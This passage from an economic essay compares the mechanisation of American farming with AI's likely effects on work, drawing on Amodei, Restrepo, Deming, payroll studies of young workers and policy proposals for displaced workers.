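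American wheat fits Amodei's account better, because demand and farmland grew fast enough for the crop to need more labour in 1909 than in 1839. Partial mechanisation was good for workers where demand and farmland were growing, but it hurt many workers elsewhere. Amodei therefore overstates how good the early stages were for workers. Correcting this strengthens his worry about AI, because workers can be hurt long before a machine does the whole job.

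Amodei's main argument is that AI differs from farm machinery in its breadth. A combine could not work in a factory or an office, but he expects AI to match most or all of what people can do with their minds, and so to be "a general labor substitute for humans". He points out that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar abilities. If a technology disrupted only one of these fields, workers could move to the other two, but AI may disrupt all three at once. It would also be good at most of the new jobs that appeared afterwards (the bottom row of the table of tasks).

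He adds that gaps in what AI can do tend to close quickly, because companies find a model's weak points and train the next one on those tasks. Gaps in what farm machines could do, such as picking corn and cotton, lasted for decades, and each one kept people in work while the number of other jobs grew.

Demirer and colleagues found that people remained a bottleneck through three generations of coding tools, so not all the gaps closed. But their estimates suggest that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while agents also took on later stages, which is the shift Amodei describes.

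He considers two places where people might keep an advantage. One is physical work, where he expects AI to speed up the development of robots and then control them. The other is work in which customers want a human, and he is less sure about this. Many people already tell him they find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. Both points are predictions, and his whole case depends on AI becoming about as general as he expects. If it does, the farming precedent loses the premise that the rest of it depends on.

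### Comparative advantage

Even a worker who is worse than AI at everything may still have something to sell, because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or teach 20 lessons in an hour, and a person can write one report or teach one lesson. The AI gives up five reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. It therefore makes sense for the person to teach and the AI to write, and a lesson can be worth up to five reports.

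Comparative advantage gives people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum pay. How much the teacher can earn depends on the price of a report. At $10 a report, the teacher can earn up to $50 an hour. If AI has made reports so plentiful that they sell for 20 cents, the most the teacher can earn is $1 an hour.

Horses had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work too, but farmers gave them up once the horses' work was worth less than their feed. Leontief noted that smaller rations of oats could have delayed their replacement by tractors. Lower wages can likewise keep people competitive, but those wages still have to cover food and housing.

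Amodei accepts the principle but doubts that it will help much. If AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even a little time spent dealing with them could outweigh the gain from hiring them. In the example, if briefing the teacher and checking the lesson take as much of the AI's time as writing five reports, nobody will hire the teacher.

The principle also requires AI's time to be scarce. Zuckerberg relies on this when he argues that compute, or computing power, will always be limited, and that it will make more sense to use it for inventions than to automate existing jobs. This is his best argument, and an economic model shows to what extent it holds.

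### Pay when AI can do every job

Autor and Thompson describe two futures. In one, AI makes possible jobs that people today cannot imagine, just as a farmer in 1900 could not have imagined a software engineer. The difficulty is then moving workers from old jobs to new ones. In the other, machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, and human labour loses its scarcity value. Some things worth owning, such as houses by the sea, would still be scarce, but most people would have no way to earn the money for them. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

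Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to pay in a world where AI can do all work. He assumes that AI could do any job if it had enough compute, that the amount of compute keeps growing, and that markets are competitive. A company will then pay a person no more than it would cost to have AI do the same work:

highest wage = compute needed for the job × value of a unit of compute

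If AI needs five units of compute to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit would produce $4 worth of output elsewhere, the bookkeeper can earn up to $20 an hour. If AI becomes five times more efficient at bookkeeping alone, the work takes one unit and the limit falls to $4. If AI becomes five times more efficient at everything, the work still takes one unit, but that unit would produce $20 worth of output elsewhere, so the limit stays at $20.

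So Zuckerberg is right that scarce compute leaves a place for paid human work. In Restrepo's model, however, pay stops growing with the economy. Suppose 100 people each earn $20 an hour, a total of $2,000 an hour. If the owners of 500 units of compute also earn $2,000 an hour, labour receives half of all income. With 49,500 units, the owners earn $198,000 and labour's share drops to 1 per cent, although nobody's pay has fallen. In Britain between 1840 and 1900, by contrast, real wages rose faster than output per worker.

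Restrepo also explains why AI would not leave whole areas of essential work to people, although a simple reading of comparative advantage might suggest that it would. If only people grew food, for example, the food supply would hold back growth in the rest of the economy, and somebody would use AI to farm. He calls such work a bottleneck. People might still do all of what he calls supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it. Pay there would still have a ceiling, since companies would automate the work if people charged more than the compute would cost.

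A more hopeful result is that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers outside it would have to offer at least as much. The result covers total wages, and individual workers can still lose badly. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone needed land and energy, they would have to bid for them against AI companies. Ricardo's farmer, who found it more profitable to give the food of fifty men to horses, is an early example of the same problem. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that wages and rents together would rise in any case, but higher rents would not help people who own no land.

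The model describes where an economy might end up, but not when. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

Since most income in this world would go to whoever owns the computers, Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Autor and Thompson propose universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. They prefer it to a universal basic income because people would own their stake outright, while an income paid from taxes would need continuing support from voters and politicians.

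## Speed and cost of the transition: farming compared with AI so far

If AI removes some jobs and creates others, workers still have to move from the old jobs to the new ones, and the speed of the change makes a large difference to how many of them are hurt. An occupation can shrink slowly through retirement and reduced hiring, but one that shrinks quickly also loses people who had expected to stay.

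### How fast farm work shrank

The American figures below come from Lebergott up to 1960 and from BLS for the 1960s, when farm employment fell from 5.5 million to 3.5 million. BLS counted about half a million fewer farm workers than Lebergott in 1960, so the total fall for 1940–1970 is the sum of the falls within each series.

| | 1900–1940 | 1940–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm share, start to end | 40.2% to 17.0% | 17.0% to 4.4% |
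| Fall in share per year | 0.58 points | 0.42 points |
| Fall in farm numbers | 2.1 million | 5.6 million |
| Fall in numbers per year | about 50,000 | about 190,000 |
| Fall in numbers per year, as a rate | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Farming's share of the workforce fell faster before 1940 than afterwards, but the number of farm workers fell more than three times as fast after 1940, when farms lost large numbers of people. Before 1940 the share fell mainly because the workforce was growing and most new workers took jobs outside farming.

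Deming and colleagues measured change across the whole labour market by adding up how much each occupational group's share of employment rose or fell over a decade. On this measure, 1940–1970 was the most turbulent period since 1880, and 1990–2017 was the calmest. People who left farming after 1940 therefore entered a labour market in which some other traditional jobs were also disappearing. Transport, for example, fell from 15 to 8 per cent of employment as cars replaced railways.

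### When retirement was no longer enough

A simple test shows roughly when farm workers must have been leaving in mid-career. Suppose everyone has a 40-year career and there are equal numbers of workers at every stage. One in forty, or 2.5 per cent, then retires each year. If nobody new joins, the workforce shrinks by a quarter in a decade without anyone leaving early:

10 ÷ 40 = 25 per cent

If numbers fall faster than that, some people must have left before retirement.

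| Decade | Fall in US farm numbers |
|---|---|
| 1910s | 8% |
| 1920s | 2% |
| 1930s | 9% |
| 1940s | 18% |
| 1950s | 24% |
| 1960s | 37% |

In the 1950s the number of people farming fell about as fast as retirement alone could explain, and in the 1960s it clearly fell faster. At least 12 per cent of the people farming in 1960, or more than 600,000, must have left farming before the end of a normal career.

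The test is lenient because some young people always went into farming. If one person joined for every two who retired, the threshold drops to 12.5 per cent a decade, which farming crossed in the 1940s. But few young people had joined for some time, so by the 1950s farmers were probably older than the test assumes and more of them were due to retire. Farming seems most likely to have crossed the threshold in the 1940s or 1950s, after most of the fall in the farm share had happened.

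People who left farming in mid-career had not necessarily lost their jobs, and many who left in the 1940s went to better-paid work in war factories. National totals also don't show what happened to particular groups. Hand picking of cotton, for example, declined after 1949 far faster than retirement alone could explain. French's evidence on hired men shows that machines could push people out of farm work even in the 1910s, when the national total was falling slowly.

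Britain's farm workforce shrank by only about 0.7 per cent a year between 1851 and 1901, far below the threshold.

### Deming's comparison with steam power

David Deming, the first author of the study of labour market turbulence, uses farm history in his essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common* to argue that AI will disrupt office work slowly. The essay is undated but probably comes from about 2024, since its latest income figures are for 2022 and it belongs with the 2024 study.

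Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and engineers had developed steam engines for ploughing by the 1830s. Yet American farms still had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920. According to Deming, this was partly because steam replaced only some of the work horses did. A farmer who bought a steam-powered thresher still needed animals to pull it, so he kept feeding them and saved little. Farmers could do without these animals only after the invention of the petrol engine and the light general-purpose tractor.

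Deming thought generative AI had reached the steam stage. Trials had found that ChatGPT made people about 20 to 25 per cent more productive at tasks such as coding, writing and customer service. Those gains apply only to the tasks that AI helps with. If such tasks take up half of a working day and AI makes people 25 per cent more productive at them, output for the whole job rises by only 11 per cent:

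1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 1.11

Output per hour on American farms quadrupled between 1930 and 1960. Deming doubted that ChatGPT could quadruple a competent professional's hourly output in any job. He also thought AI was too expensive and made too many mistakes to cause much disruption until somebody developed complementary inventions.

For programming, the figure of 20 to 25 per cent is out of date. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests completed per developer per month had roughly doubled. Farm output per hour took about 15 years to double at the 1930–1960 rate.

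The additional pull requests were larger than before, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. By this stricter method, AI raised output about 1.5-fold. Output rose about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and rose further as they gained experience.

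The company is close to a best case because it did not limit how much its developers could spend on AI tools. The developers chose when to start using the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain. The gains were concentrated in newer code and hardly appeared in older code, much as the Fordson tractor helped wheat farmers a lot but did little for corn farmers.

Deming was right that AI needed complementary inventions, but some arrived within a couple of years. Coding agents, unlike chatbots, can write and test a change on their own. At this company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing before the order to about 90 per cent by April 2026. Reliability was also less of an obstacle than Deming expected, since developers did not have to undo or fix changes more often than before.

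People still had to review the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated tools soon checked more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Review held developers back as the need for horses had held back steam threshing, but machines began to take over reviewing within months. The doubling counts changes to code, and Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller increase in finished software.

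Deming's expectation that disruption would take decades now looks doubtful for programming, though it may still hold for other office work. By early 2026, nearly one in five American companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Oman Observer. Tractors took almost four decades after the first petrol models of 1902 to reach a similar share of farms. But a company can try a chatbot for a few dollars, whereas a farmer who bought a tractor had committed himself to using it. Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale points out in the article that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them.

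### White-collar jobs that never appeared

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019. The estimate comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the report.

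White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million below its old trend, but 800,000 of that gap is growth that didn't happen rather than jobs that were lost. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

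White-collar employment as a whole fell by 700,000 in three and a half years, or about 0.6 per cent a year. That is close to the rate at which farm numbers fell between 1900 and 1940, and well below the 2.5 per cent a year that retirement could absorb. Employers could therefore make cuts of this size without dismissing anyone.

A slow fall in the total can still hurt young people badly. In the retirement test, an occupation of constant size hires 2.5 per cent of its workforce each year. If employers cut hiring by a fifth, the occupation shrinks by only:

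0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per cent a year

Most people in the occupation would hardly notice, but one in five would-be entrants would have to find other work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and divided them into five groups.

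Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the other three groups, it grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, total employment grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall.

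Employment of young people in these jobs declined because employers were hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

AI would explain this well, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it is the cause. Exposed and less exposed jobs had already followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and exposed jobs employ more graduates. Employment growth for young workers differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and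 remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

That is the best reason in the data to doubt that AI is the main cause. Something else, such as the recent slowdown in hiring, may have reduced graduate jobs. A slowdown harms people looking for a first job more than those who already have one. But AI may harm graduates because it is good at the knowledge they learn from books. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Higher interest rates alone are a poor explanation, because the gap kept widening long after they peaked.

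The payroll sample also over-represents large firms, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that the estimates that allow for hiring changes at each firm have become more sensitive to the method of calculation.

### Graduates' unemployment in 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to compare the summer of 2026, when a new class started looking for jobs, with previous summers. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. If AI were keeping graduates out of work in large numbers, the effect should have shown up that summer.

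Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. The only contrary result was some evidence that graduates fared worse in occupations where people can work remotely.

Fairlie and Wu's results and the payroll figures can both be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a hospital does not add to employment in jobs exposed to AI, but is not unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. Neither study shows whether the jobs such graduates take are as good as the ones they wanted.

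NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who made around 450 applications and had 19 interviews without getting an offer. Young people with new degrees have a higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but economists disagree about how much AI has to do with it.

Older evidence that AI has caused little disruption to jobs deserves less weight now. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes an analysis with the Budget Lab at Yale that found a broadly stable mix of occupations 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The analysis runs only to August 2025, before most companies had used AI agents. One would also expect a stable mix if employers were cutting only entry-level hiring.

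Some office work was already shrinking before generative AI. Deming and colleagues find that the share of workers in office and administrative support fell by 22 per cent between 2012 and 2022, close to farming's usual decline of 20 to 25 per cent a decade. Any count of lost office jobs therefore includes some that older software would have removed anyway.

Employers have very probably cut hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI, and AI is likely one of the reasons, though the evidence does not show that it is the main one.

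### Skills for the next job

At an event described in Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, University of Chicago economist Erik Hurst argued that displaced farmers had an easier time than many later workers because they could learn factory work quickly. He asks whether a new technology replaces workers or helps them, whether displaced workers can use their skills elsewhere, what obstacles they face, and how quickly the change happens. Farmers did well on skills and timing because factories were growing and the work required little training.

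When factories themselves shed workers, no growing industry nearby was ready to hire them. Hurst says as a result, about two million American men dropped out of the workforce over the past 25 years, mostly outside recessions.

Hurst's account fits white farm owners and their sons better than it fits the Black workers whom southern mills rarely hired or the displaced farmhands in French's study.

Office workers may find it harder to change occupations than farmhands did. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations will have to change jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs, many of them in healthcare, construction and management, require a credential. A farmhand could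 start on an assembly line within days, but an office clerk who wants to become a nurse has to complete and pay for years of study.

McKinsey's estimate of eleven million people in ten years is about 0.7 per cent of the American workforce each year, compared with about 0.3 per cent a year for the fall in farm numbers between 1940 and 1970. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many of the farm losses came from retirement, but the coming change would probably be large by historical standards if McKinsey is right. Its range is wide, from 6 to 16 million, and the firm sells advice on this kind of change.

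### Moving, and owning the machines

Most farm workers who changed jobs also had to move, because most of the jobs that replaced farm work were in towns. Deming and colleagues note that their measure of labour market change leaves out these moves. Sharecroppers lost their homes along with their work. Office workers mostly live in cities already and can look for another job without moving. This helps only if other employers nearby are hiring, and moving to another city will not help much if AI does the same work everywhere.

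Farm families who owned their land had something to sell or rent out when they left. Those who stayed often took over their neighbours' fields. The number of American farms halved between 1930 and 1960, while the average farm nearly tripled in size. By 2022 the median farm household had an income of $95,418, well above the national median of $74,580, and the median for households with large farms was about $506,000. Many of the hired workers who still pick fruit are poor seasonal migrants. Farm owners have gained more from a century of higher productivity than the people they employ have.

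Most office workers own neither the AI model nor the company that uses it. Some are in a better position than farm labourers were, because an AI model costs little to rent. A self-employed accountant can use one to serve more clients and keep the extra income, at least until competitors do the same and fees fall. A salaried accountant's employer decides whether to respond to the savings by raising pay, lowering prices or cutting staff.

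Cheap access may also matter on farms today. In *Automation or Augmentation*, Hankins, Kim and Villacis report that 68 per cent of large family farms in the United States use yield monitors or yield and soil maps, compared with 13 per cent of small ones. They think chatbots could narrow such gaps because small farms can afford them, while expensive machines such as strawberry-picking robots will probably go to large farms first.

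### Policies for farmers and proposals for AI

American governments gave farmers a great deal of help, but most of it went to those who stayed in farming. From 1933, federal programmes supported crop prices and paid growers to plant less. Farmers with more to sell or more land to leave idle received more, while hired workers with neither received nothing directly. In the cotton South, the payments also gave landlords a reason to dismiss tenants. A subsidy that paid companies for AI-related losses could fail workers in the same way if they had no right to a share.

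Extension services also worked mainly for farm owners. Under a 1914 law, federal, state and local governments paid for agents who taught farmers better methods. Their teaching raised output and helped many families, but it also sped up Cochrane's treadmill, which hurt farmers who were slow to change.

Hankins and colleagues want extension services to do the same for AI. North Carolina State University already runs introductory workshops, and a national foundation offers farmers a free chatbot. Hankins and colleagues also call for better broadband and for rules that let farmers keep control of their data. These measures would help people use AI in their current jobs, but would do little for someone whose employer no longer needs them.

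Schooling did more for those who left farming. About one in eleven young Americans finished high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940. This education let farm children become clerks, nurses or mechanics. Schooling explains perhaps a fifth of the worldwide move out of farming. But it took a generation to work and did little for a 45-year-old farmhand. It also depended on knowing roughly what skills employers would want, which is much harder to predict with AI.

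Congress passed none of the proposals to retrain displaced cotton pickers, although retraining is the obvious remedy for older workers. According to the Oman Observer article, retraining programmes are still slow and short of money. Unemployment insurance, the main American programme for people out of work, pays those who have lost a job, so it excludes many new graduates who never got one. If AI's first effect is that employers hire fewer beginners, unemployment insurance will miss many of the people affected.

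Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can hold out for better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff.

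Farm history supports him on the main point, since millions of farm families left once war factories were hiring and the government was paying for training and moves. Public jobs would also give employers more reason to automate, as in Brownstone's model of Indian rice farming. This added incentive matters less if the public jobs are good and lasting.

It is uncertain whether support for workers displaced by AI would have to be permanent. The economist Anton Korinek, who was about to join Anthropic when he spoke to the New York Times, warned that existing programmes help people through temporary shocks and that AI could be a permanent one. The farm programmes are not an encouraging precedent for telling the two apart, because Congress introduced price supports as an emergency measure in 1933 and American farmers still receive them.
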